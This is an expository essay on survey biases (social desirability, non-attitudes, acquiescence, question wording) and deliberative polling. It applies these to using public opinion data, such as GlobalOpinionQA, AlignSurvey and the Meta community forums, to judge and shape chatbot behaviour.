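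Using two national samples of American adults, Fisher and Katz (2000) went further and argued that the correlation is evidence that a values questionnaire works. People gain most by claiming the values their culture considers most important, so social desirability should affect answers about those values the most. On this view, the gap between raw and corrected answers shows how far a value is public rather than private.

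That may be a good way to study a culture, but it doesn't make the individual answers accurate. If Americans exaggerate their concern for others because America prizes it, the survey measures the norm rather than how much each person cares. The argument also fits poorly with the Israeli and Finnish results, in which high scorers did not move towards the priorities of the people around them.

Later studies examined Paulhus's two components, impression management and self-deception, separately. Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, surveyed 224 Italians, most of them young. As in 1997, impression management was more strongly associated with values that promote harmony than with self-focused values. Self-deception showed a different pattern.

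*The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* compares the portraits with a test that is harder to fake. Participants sorted words on a computer as fast as they could. Those who put power above universalism should be faster when words about power share a category with words meaning "important". Among 73 participants, impression management correlated with all four of the values studied:

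| Value | Correlation with impression management |
|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.28 |
| Benevolence | 0.26 |
| Achievement | −0.28 |
| Power | −0.36 |

It had no significant correlation with the sorting test, and self-deception had none with either measure. On the portraits, participants put benevolence first and power last among the four values, but their sorting speeds showed no average preference for the kinder values.

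This looks like evidence of exaggeration, though not strong evidence. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in answers, and with 73 people its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.48. If high scorers were distorting their answers, those answers should also have matched their sorting speeds less closely. The study found no sign of this, but its sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

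A sorting test does not record someone's true values. In an earlier study by Dentale and colleagues (2017), such tests suggested that people put power and achievement above universalism and benevolence, but Souchon and colleagues (2017) found that people put universalism above power. Dentale and colleagues also had participants divide imaginary money with someone else. Sorting speeds correlated with how participants divided the money, while their stated values correlated only with their self-reported behaviour. That second correlation weakened after a correction for social desirability, as expected if people had flattered themselves on both questionnaires.

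Schwartz and Bardi considered whether people pay lip service to values, and replied that questionnaire answers predict behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation. They also cited the Israeli and Finnish data as evidence that socially desirable responding is unrelated to rating values as important. That claim is too strong, because the 1997 study found weak evidence of a link.

Their point about behaviour is stronger. For example, Schwartz reports that Israeli students of economics and business rated power at 3.54 on the six-point scale, compared with 2.66 among humanities students. Students who cared more about money and status had apparently chosen degrees to match, so the answers contain real information about how people differ.

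But people can all overrate a value without weakening the link between their ratings and their behaviour. Suppose the norm for benevolence is 6 and everyone, like the teacher in the first section, shifts a quarter of the way from their true view to the norm. Someone whose true rating is 2 reports 3, and someone whose true rating is 4 reports 4.5. These answers still correlate perfectly with people's true views, so they would predict behaviour just as well as the true views would.

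Schwartz's usual adjustment doesn't correct for people overrating the values they are meant to hold. He recommends correcting for each respondent's average rating across all the items, because some people rate everything highly. But if someone rates both benevolence portraits a point too high and both power portraits a point too low, her average doesn't change, so the correction doesn't remove the bias.

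### Support for democracy

The World Values Survey asks people to rate "having a democratic political system" as a way of governing their country. In nearly every country, including many dictatorships, large majorities call it good. Yet in some countries many people also approve of a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections.

Inglehart (2003), in *How Solid Is Mass Support for Democracy*, found that people's stated support for democracy was a relatively poor guide to how democratic their country was. Trust in other people, tolerance and political activity predicted this better, even though the questions about them did not mention democracy. This suggests that some of the stated support is shallow, but a country can also be undemocratic because its rulers ignore what people sincerely want.

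Some respondents who say they support democracy are sincere but mean something else by it. The survey also asks which features are essential to democracy, and the list includes the army taking over when the government is incompetent and people obeying their rulers. *Democracy Misunderstood* (Kirsch and Welzel, 2019) found that many people understand democracy in such authoritarian ways. A man who wants the army in charge and calls that democracy has understood the question differently from the researchers, and a more private survey would not change his answer.

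The clearest evidence of how much people value democracy comes from asking what they would give up for it. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) had Americans choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions. Only a small fraction put democratic principles ahead of factors such as party and policy. The rest may still have valued democracy, but not enough to vote for someone whose policies they disliked. The results show that near-universal approval of democracy is weak evidence of how strongly people value it, but they don't show what percentage of people only pretend to support it.

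### Survey answers as a standard for language models

AI researchers use the same surveys to judge whose opinions a language model's answers resemble. Durmus and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. When the model was not told to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers were closest to those from the United States and some European and South American countries.

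The benchmark's score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is 0 when they match. Suppose 90% of a country's respondents say democracy is good, but only 70% privately think so. A model that answers "good" 90% of the time scores a perfect 1. A model that answers "good" 70% of the time, matching what people privately think, scores about 0.8, so it counts as less representative of the country.

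This matters more when developers both train and test a model on survey answers. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on more than 400,000 survey records and 44,000 interview dialogues. The records include the European Social Survey, for which Schwartz proposed his portraits. They then trained the models further on specific tasks, using questionnaires and treating each respondent's answer as correct. They shuffled the answer options so that the models couldn't learn to favour a position on the list, but shuffling cannot remove a respondent's own preference for the respectable option.

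One task was to predict from a person's background whether their attitude on a topic was positive, neutral or negative. General-purpose models, the newest from early 2025, were right at most 45% of the time, while specially trained models reached 55–57%. The attitudes came from 161 interviews that social scientists conducted and six experts labelled. If an interviewee had exaggerated her support for a policy to please the interviewer, a model that correctly predicted her private doubts would have been marked wrong.

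## Opinions on a law that did not exist

Survey respondents can exaggerate a view they hold, such as how much they value kindness, but they can also give an opinion when they have none. In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the early research, reports that 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took a side.

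Other questions about obscure or invented legislation drew similar responses. Smith reports that when Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, 26% to 31% gave an opinion. Bishop's team later invented a "1995 Social Security Reform Act", and Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion* reports that 22% to 25% gave an opinion on repealing it.

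In the first of Bishop's experiments, people could say that they didn't know, but the interviewers didn't suggest it. His team suspected that some respondents didn't want to admit ignorance, so they tried adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue". HuffPost reports that in one experiment this cut the share giving an opinion on the Public Affairs Act from 24% to 4%.

The opinions were baseless, but most people probably didn't choose them at random. Smith describes three ways a respondent might arrive at one. She may confuse the invented law with a real one, which seems to be rare. She may guess what the law does from its name and answer from her general outlook. Or she may understand nothing and choose a side to avoid saying "don't know". Smith thinks many supporters of the Monetary Control Bill, which was actually about bank regulation, had guessed from its name that it would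 curb inflation.

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also give opinions on policies that didn't exist. Earlier American research had found this mostly among less educated people. In Britain, however, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do it, and the link was stronger when the question about interest came first. Perhaps people who have just said they follow politics find it harder to admit they have never heard of a law. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give such opinions, but this effect was weaker. Sturgis and Smith conclude that respondents work out what the question probably means and answer in line with their party loyalties and the political debates of the day, rather than answering at random.

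Polls by the company YouGov show how little it takes to set off those loyalties. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, describes a British poll in which 18% gave an opinion, split evenly. YouGov told some respondents that politicians from one party wanted repeal. Labour voters answered as follows:

| What the question mentioned | For repeal | Against repeal |
|---|---|---|
| No party | 12% | 11% |
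| Conservative politicians want repeal | 10% | 24% |
| Labour politicians want repeal | 19% | 4% |

Jones points out that the groups were small, but an American version with larger groups produced the same pattern. When YouGov told people that President Obama wanted to repeal the Act, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When it attributed the idea to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

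### Stable views and coin tosses

People may lack settled opinions on issues that politicians really argue about, as well as on invented laws. The political scientist Philip Converse found evidence of this in 1964, using a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, on subjects such as foreign aid, school desegregation and federal housing. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. The correlations between answers in one survey and the next were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, far lower than for party loyalty.

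Real changes of opinion probably don't explain the shifting answers. The overall totals barely moved, so the huge numbers of people switching in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. The answers from 1956 also predicted those from 1960 about as well as the answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, a correlation of 0.3 over two years should have fallen to about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 over four.

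Converse proposed what he called a black-and-white model. Some people hold a view and never change it, and everyone else answers at random. Suppose that 30 people in 100 hold a view, the other 70 toss a fair coin each time, and the sample splits evenly between yes and no. All 30 of the first group repeat their answer, and so do 35 of the coin tossers, by luck. The share who give the same answer twice is therefore

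0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, or 65%

This is Converse's figure of 13 in 20. To find the correlation, count yes as +1 and no as −1. In an evenly split sample, the average answer is 0 and the variance is 1, so the correlation equals the average product of the first and second answers. That product is always 1 for people with a view and averages 0 for people who answer at random, so the correlation is 0.3, the share of people with a view. More than half of the 65% who were consistent gave the same answer twice by chance, so someone who sees only the 65% figure might wrongly think that most of them had opinions.

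Converse used the third survey to test the model. If the model is right, everyone who switched sides between the first two surveys is a coin tosser, so half of them should switch again. Of the 65 people who gave the same answer twice, 30 will certainly repeat it and about half of the other 35 will, so about 73% of the 65 should give the same answer a third time. On the question he thought the model would fit best, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the fit was almost perfect. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real view on that question. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had truly changed their minds.

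### Vague questions, mixed feelings and lazy answers

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same survey and argued that people have stable attitudes but report them inconsistently because the questions are vaguely worded. Once he allowed for this vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

Converse's figures can't easily settle the matter. Suppose that all 100 people have a firm view, but the question is so vague that each of them picks the side matching her view only 77% of the time. She gives the same answer twice if she is right both times or wrong both times:

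0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

The correlation in Achen's version is again about 0.3. A third survey can't distinguish it from Converse's if the sample is evenly split, because both versions predict that 73% of people who gave the same answer twice will repeat it and that half of those who switched will switch again. A fourth survey would show a small difference, with 39% of people giving the same answer all four times in Converse's version and 36% in Achen's. A near-perfect fit over three surveys is therefore weaker evidence for coin tossing than it appears.

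Stable averages across several questions on a topic also don't show that most people have opinions on it. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found that such averages were much more stable than single answers, and argued that most of the public has stable policy opinions. But suppose Converse was right, and the same 30% of people hold firm views on ten related questions, each always on the same side, while the other 70% have no opinions and answer by coin toss. Each coin tosser's ten answers mostly cancel out, leaving an average near zero. The correlation between the averages in two surveys is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7/10), or about 0.81.

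Converse's better evidence came from people who brought up a subject without prompting. Their answers on that subject were nearly as stable as party loyalty. If wording alone made answers unstable, theirs should have been unstable too. This favours Converse, although people who care about an issue may also find it easier to work out what a vague question means. He also argued that members of Congress would give the same answers about 18 times in 20, but Smith objects that Converse never surveyed them twice.

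Zaller and Feldman doubted both sides of this dispute. They argued that people answer from whichever of their conflicting ideas come to mind, an account John Zaller developed in a 1992 book. If 77% of a woman's ideas favor one side and she answers from the first one she thinks of, her answers in repeated surveys would look exactly like those of one of Achen's respondents.

The accounts differ on what should happen when researchers change what people are thinking about. If people answered as if by coin toss, or made random errors in reporting a fixed attitude, their answers wouldn't shift in any particular direction. If Zaller is right, their answers would move towards whatever they had just heard, as happened in the experiments on question order and in the polls that named a party. This is good evidence for Zaller on unfamiliar issues. But Achen isn't entirely wrong about them, because people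 who can't tell what a vague question means may look for clues in the previous one. In the experiments by Tourangeau and Rasinski, clearer wording removed the effect of question order.

Psychologists reached a similar view by studying choices between bets. People often choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second bet when asked what each is worth. No single ranking of the two bets could produce both answers. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists who first demonstrated such reversals, argued that people construct their preferences as they answer rather than looking them up, so different tasks produce different preferences.

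A constructed preference may still contain information about a person's values, whereas a non-attitude contains none. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if someone picks one chatbot response over another in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to say that she weakly prefers it. Researchers can't tell from a single answer whether a rater or survey respondent has a constructed preference or a non-attitude.

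In 1991 Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, offered an explanation based on the effort it takes to answer a question properly. People who are tired or bored may settle for the first acceptable answer. Some search their memories less thoroughly, while others skip recall and judgement and choose an answer the wording suggests. Unlike the other accounts, this one implies that a person who has an opinion may fail to give it because the question came forty minutes into an interview.

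It also helps to explain acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. The psychologist Douglas Jackson rewrote a questionnaire on authoritarianism so that every statement meant the opposite, and gave both versions to the same people. Those who agreed with the original statements tended to agree with the reversed ones too.

Estimates of how many people agree with a statement regardless of its content usually range from 10% to 20%. Suppose that 15% do so and everyone else is evenly divided on whether a chatbot should write jokes about religion. Then 57.5% will agree in one survey that it should write them, and the same share will agree in another that it should refuse. A developer who ran only one of the surveys would see a clear majority for whichever statement it used.

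Besides laziness, some people may agree out of politeness or deference to a researcher of higher status, although studies conflict on whether people of lower social status agree more. Researchers often mix in reversed statements, but this only moves habitual agreers to the middle of the scale, which may not reflect their views. Asking directly what a chatbot should do and listing the possible answers gives people no statement to agree with. Even so, *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, 2005) noted that agree/disagree questions remained extremely popular, including in major American surveys.

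These accounts can all be true of different people, or of one person on different questions, but they call for different remedies. If Achen is right about a question, a developer should rewrite it. If Krosnick is right, a shorter survey would help. If Zaller is right, the developer would learn more by asking the question in several contexts and seeing how much the answers change. If Converse is right, most respondents have no opinion to report, so rewording won't help and the developer has to find a way to leave them out.

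### What "don't know" removes

The obvious way to leave out people who have no opinion is to offer a "don't know" option. Smith reports that this typically raises the share who say they don't know by 20 to 25 percentage points. When an American survey in 1978 asked people how liberal or conservative they were, 4.7% said they didn't know when the interviewer didn't mention that option, and 22.4% said so when the interviewer did.

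Some people give an opinion even when they are offered a way to decline. YouGov included "unsure" in its American poll, and 15% still gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act. The option also removes people who do have something to report. In the 1956 election survey, interviewers recorded that about 60% of those who didn't take a side had no opinion, but 34% were unsure which side to take. In a survey on wind energy, interviewers classed 45% of the "don't know" answers as ambivalence. According to Krosnick, people who have a view may also choose "don't know" to avoid the effort of working it out.

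Smith also raises the possibility that someone with an unpopular opinion may say "don't know" because it is less embarrassing than the truth and less dishonest than claiming the popular view. He calls this a half-way social desirability effect. Offering a "don't know" option could therefore reduce the reporting of non-attitudes as opinions but increase social desirability bias.

### Do random answers cancel out?

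Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that ignorance among individuals matters much less for the public as a whole. If uninformed people answer at random, about as many will err in one direction as in the other, so in a large enough sample their errors cancel out and the total reflects the people who have real views.

Suppose that a developer asks whether a chatbot should add a safety warning to every answer about health. Of every 100 respondents, 30 have thought about it. They oppose the rule by 70 to 30, mostly because people stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. The other 70 toss fair coins. The share in favour is

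0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44, or 44%

The survey gets the winning side right, as Page and Shapiro would expect. But the random answers shrink that side's lead from 40 points among people with views to 12 in the full sample, so an issue on which informed people largely agree looks fairly close.

Now suppose that those 70 people don't toss coins. A safety warning sounds responsible, so they favour the rule by 60 to 40. The share in favour becomes

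0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51, or 51%

The survey now shows a majority for a rule that most people with a view on it oppose. A larger sample can't fix this, because it only measures the 51% more precisely. With these numbers, the majority flips once support among people without a view passes about 59%, which is not far above an even split.

The two errors combine when a respondent has no opinion. The formula in the first section treats an answer as a weighted average of the respondent's true view and the norm she perceives. If she has no view, the weight on it, a, is zero, and the norm alone determines her answer. People without opinions may therefore be the most affected by social desirability. They may not all answer alike, because they can disagree about which answer is respectable, as Stocké's respondents did.

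A Gallup poll that Smith discusses provides some evidence of such a tilt. In the poll, 96% of people had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but only about two thirds knew that the budget was in deficit. Among those who called a balanced budget very important, 65% knew about the deficit, compared with 85% of those who thought it unimportant. Smith suggests that people who knew or cared little about budgets may have seen "important" as the proper answer. But people who knew more may also have had different politics, which could explain the pattern too.

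Page defended collective opinion again in *Is Public Opinion an Illusion?* (2007), a reply to a book by Bishop. He accepted Bishop's many examples of misleading polls, but argued that they don't show the public lacks collective preferences or that surveys can't measure them. He thought good questions usually reveal meaningful preferences, even on obscure subjects. For example, a Democrat who opposes a law because Republicans support it may be using a sensible shortcut if she usually disagrees with them once she knows the details. Smith similarly points out that a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage without knowing the current one.

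The cancelling-out argument also works better for changes over time than for a single result. If support for the warning rule among people with views rose from 30% to 50%, and the others kept favouring it by 60 to 40, the survey result would rise from 51% to 57%. This would understate the change but get the direction right. That does little to help a developer who has to decide now whether to adopt the rule.

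The benefit of a "don't know" option depends on how many people without views choose it. If five in six of them did, as in Bishop's experiment, support for the rule among those still answering would fall from 51% to 38%, much closer to the 30% among people with views. If only 20 to 25 of the 70 people without views did, support would still be between 48% and 49%. If a third of the informed opponents also chose "don't know" in the first case, because arguing against safety warnings looks irresponsible, support would be 46% instead of 38%. The developer still wouldn't know what the people who chose "don't know" would think if they learned about the subject and discussed it.

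## Deliberative polls: answers before and after discussion

Researchers use deliberative polls to estimate what people would think about a subject if they learned about it and discussed it. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988 and ran the first poll in Britain in 1994. He thinks most people sensibly ignore the details of public issues because one opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything. A participant in a deliberative poll is one of only a few hundred people and discusses the subject with about a dozen of them. Her opinion counts for more, so she has more reason to work it out.

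### How the method works

The organisers draw a random sample of the public and ask their opinions in an ordinary questionnaire. They then give participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which a committee of people with differing views has checked for accuracy and balance. Participants usually meet for a weekend. As Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, the organisers randomly divide them into small groups, each with a moderator trained not to hint at personal views. The groups discuss the arguments in the briefing, add their own, and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original questions again in confidence. Nobody asks them to vote or reach agreement on the proposals.

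Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without seeing the briefing or joining the discussions. Researchers subtract its change from the participants' change:

effect of taking part = (participants' average after − before) − (control group's average after − before)

This removes shifts that would have happened anyway, for example because of the news. Fishkin and Luskin describe a version with an extra questionnaire on arrival, which could also show how far people had shifted before the discussions began.

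According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in opinion after discussion "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people were better informed and more engaged. This is the reason to treat the later answers as considered values, but it holds only if the participants resemble the public and changed their minds because of the arguments.

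### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844 from its randomly sampled panel. Groups of about 13 discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. These were some of the largest shifts in support:

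| Proposal | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Let in fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
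| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group hardly changed. Fishkin and his colleagues focused on 26 proposals on which the parties took opposite sides and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme answer. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of these, and slightly further apart on a few, such as a Green New Deal and expanding oil and gas production.

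Partisans who had started at 0 or 10 on the 11-point scale moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would have happened without discussion, because someone who marks 10 can only stay or come down, and many people's answers vary from one survey to the next. But the control group's answers should move for the same reasons, and the shifts remained significant after Fishkin and colleagues compared them with the control group's.

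### Deliberative polls on AI

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants talked by video on a platform that managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet people to contribute. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups. The results appear in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

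The clearest shift was against letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Before | After | Change after subtracting the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.60 |

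In Germany, about half of the fall also appeared in the control group, whose members had discussed nothing. Support rose for using past conversations if users know about it and can delete their history. The rise exceeded the control group's change by 0.99 points in Spain, 0.57 in Brazil and 0.51 in the United States. In Germany, it was smaller and not statistically significant.

Few other proposals shifted so consistently. Of 144 comparisons with the control groups (36 questions in four countries), 30 were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. The count of 30 may be too high, because Chang and colleagues used t-tests that treat participants as independent, which they aren't after a weekend of talking to each other. If groups had ten members and group members' changes of opinion had a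 correlation of only 0.05, the standard errors should be √(1 + 9 × 0.05) = 1.2 times as large.

One proposal, similar to the question about religious jokes, would let chatbots with an entertaining personality say things that some people might find offensive. Support rose from 45% to 53% in the United States and fell from 52% to 46% in Brazil, but the change in average ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's in either country.

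After considering the alternatives, fewer participants wanted chatbots to remind users with every response that they were talking to a bot. Like the safety warning on every health answer, this is the rule that sounds most responsible. Support fell from 34% before the discussions to 19% afterwards among Americans, and from 22% to 6% in Spain. In both countries, participants shifted towards less frequent reminders by significantly more than the control group.

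Discussion also reduced the number of people without an answer. Before the event, 19% of German participants didn't know whether chatbots meant for amusement should favour edgy responses over inoffensive ones, compared with 5% afterwards. Support rose by 5 points, opposition by 1, and the share in the middle by 7 or 8. Some of the people who no longer answered "don't know" had probably formed a view, but others may have felt they ought to have one after a weekend on the subject.

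Chang and colleagues are too confident in calling the participants highly representative and saying that the results generalise to each country's population. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its panels, which people join by choice. A third of them were interested in taking part, and the final participants made up only 9.4% of those interviewed. Weighting the answers by age, gender and education doesn't correct for an unusual willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The report compares participants' attitudes with the control group's to check whether they were typical, but the control group came from the same pool of interested people.

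Meta responded to the results mostly by publishing them. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), the company said it would share the findings for others to use and hold another forum in more countries. Shortly before publication, Democracy Technologies quoted a speaker on the project who said they were still working out how best to bring such input "into our system".

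The next forum took place in October 2024. Meta lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, who discussed how AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf, should personalise what they do and interact with users. Keeping people until the end can be difficult. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national deliberative poll on AI in which only 271 of 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the final survey.

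Five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined Meta for a forum on AI agents in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the findings without percentages. Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if users had to give final approval. Neither this summary nor the announcement in Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* names a product that changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, said the results underscored the importance of areas Cohere already focused on. In another forum, on AI wearables, 319 Americans discussed data sharing and the roles of government and companies, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

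Governments may find it easier to act on such results. More than 900 people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires used a state platform to weigh 19 options for recovery. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), says their plan is already shaping decisions on burying power lines and speeding up permits. The piece presents the project's side, so it isn't an independent assessment. The state planned to use the same programme in June 2026 for discussions of AI's effects on the economy, this time with a random sample.

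### Pressure from the group

Participants in a deliberative poll answer the final questions without an interviewer, but they have just spent a weekend with a dozen people whose good opinion they may want. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean. Fishkin and his colleagues describe Sunstein's two reasons. The first is that in a group that leans one way, most arguments will support that side. The second, which is much closer to social desirability bias, is that people compare their views with others' and adjust them to fit in.

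In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this with about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, people from Boulder had generally become more liberal and people from Colorado Springs more conservative, even when they gave their views anonymously.

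Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll is designed to prevent this. Random assignment mixes people who disagree, the briefing supplies arguments for both sides, and moderators ask for any that are missing. Participants never have to reveal their final view to the group. In America in One Room, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence them.

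This is a good answer to the problem of one-sided arguments, which was extreme in the Colorado groups, but a less convincing answer to the pressure to fit in. The rating of moderators doesn't measure pressure from other participants, and the anonymous answers in Colorado suggest that a confidential questionnaire doesn't undo the effects of the discussion.

The model in the first section shows how this might work. Suppose that the teacher's private view of the joke question stays at 40 throughout. Both questionnaires are confidential, so only her self-image affects her answer, with a weight of 0.3. Before the weekend she thinks that a decent person would say 80, and she answers 43.6. If the group convinces her that a decent person would say 10, her second answer is

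(3 × 40 + 0.3 × 10)/3.3 = 37.3

Her answer has fallen by about 6 points out of 100, or about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, without any change in her private view. That is the size of the American shift on past conversations. Subtracting the control group's change doesn't remove this effect, because the control group never met. But with these weights, even a norm that moved from one end of the scale to the other would shift her answer by only 0.9 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Republicans' average support for making undocumented immigrants go home fell by 2.6 points on that scale, which would be hard to explain this way.

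Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for conformity in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. If members were giving in to one another, their answers should have been closer together after the discussion. The answers converged only slightly. Groups did not routinely become more extreme or shift towards the views of their socially advantaged members. This is reassuring, although Fishkin co-wrote the paper. The test could also miss a pressure that affected everyone equally, since answers can all shift in the respectable direction without getting closer together.

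Results from a 2007 deliberative poll in Bulgaria count against a general shift of that kind. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that support for making Roma live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, as expected if participants were trying to look tolerant. But agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease" rose from 60% to 69%. People who only wanted to look tolerant would not have become more willing to say that. Perhaps participants had come to see bad conditions in these neighbourhoods as a reason to end segregation.

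### Does the briefing decide the result?

Fishkin and his colleagues say that in deliberative polls that tested the parts of the method separately, people who received only information hardly changed their opinions. This is some evidence against the charge that the briefing steers the result, but it makes what happens in the group discussions more important. The briefing could also still influence opinions through those discussions, because moderators lead the groups through its arguments.

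Immigration is the hardest case, because Republicans shifted a long way while Democrats mostly held or strengthened their positions. In *Can deliberation save democracy?*, Bzdek (2026) reports Fishkin's explanation that many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, and the discussions made clear that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Deliberative polls are partly meant to correct false beliefs. But someone has to choose which facts to include, and equally accurate material on, say, pressure on public services might have led to a smaller shift.

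There was no consistent slant to the left, since Democrats dropped expensive proposals after learning what they would cost. A direct test would be to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, all of them accurate, and compare the results.

The concern is greater when a company pays for a discussion of its own products. After the 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in every country. But an advisory committee had vetted the briefing, and some participants may have become more positive because they tried a chatbot and liked it. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points over the same period.

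### Do the shifts last?

Fishkin and his colleagues report that some of the effects of America in One Room faded, but that more than a year later participants and the control group still differed sharply in how they intended to vote. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, participants eventually went back to their old views but were more likely to stay active in civic life.

Conformity would explain the return to old views, because the pressure ended when participants went home. They may also have forgotten the arguments, or gone back to friends and news sources that gave them only one side. If so, their answers at the end of the weekend could still be the better guide to what they would think under good conditions. But a developer who relied on those answers might adopt a rule that most of the same people would oppose a year later. Whether considered values should count for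 more than everyday ones is a separate question.

### Letting a model write the group's statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help groups find common ground without meeting. It is a language model that reads each person's written opinion and drafts statements that the whole group might support. Participants rate the drafts and criticise the leading one, and the model then revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports a test with over 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants consistently preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. The researchers also used it in an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

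Participants don't have to argue face to face, so a confident speaker can't dominate the discussion. But they learn from the group statement what the others supposedly think. In the terms of the earlier model, each participant gets a clear estimate of the norm, N, instead of having to guess it. If her view then shifts towards the statement, she may have found it persuasive or may just want to agree with the group. A preference for the model's statements doesn't show which, because people may like a statement that is vague enough for each of them to read in her own way.

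In a later experiment, reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026), AI agents deliberated about AI policy on behalf of 746 people. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have deliberated themselves. The agents shifted policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, and had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. A participant could therefore gain influence by writing pushier instructions, without a better argument.

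## Surveys on self-driving cars: how the choices on offer shape the answer

A respondent who is honest, informed and sure of her view can still give a misleading answer if the survey doesn't offer the answer she wants to give. Surveys on self-driving cars show how much this can matter. They ask whom a car should save when its brakes fail and it can't save everyone. Such crashes may be very rare, but the software has to do something when they happen, and some researchers have proposed using the public's answers to choose what it does.

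### Approving of a car and wanting to buy it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, who were paid 25 cents each. In one, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger. About 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. The same people rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and their median answer was 85. Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended on the number of lives at stake. In another survey, only 23% approved when it would save a single pedestrian.

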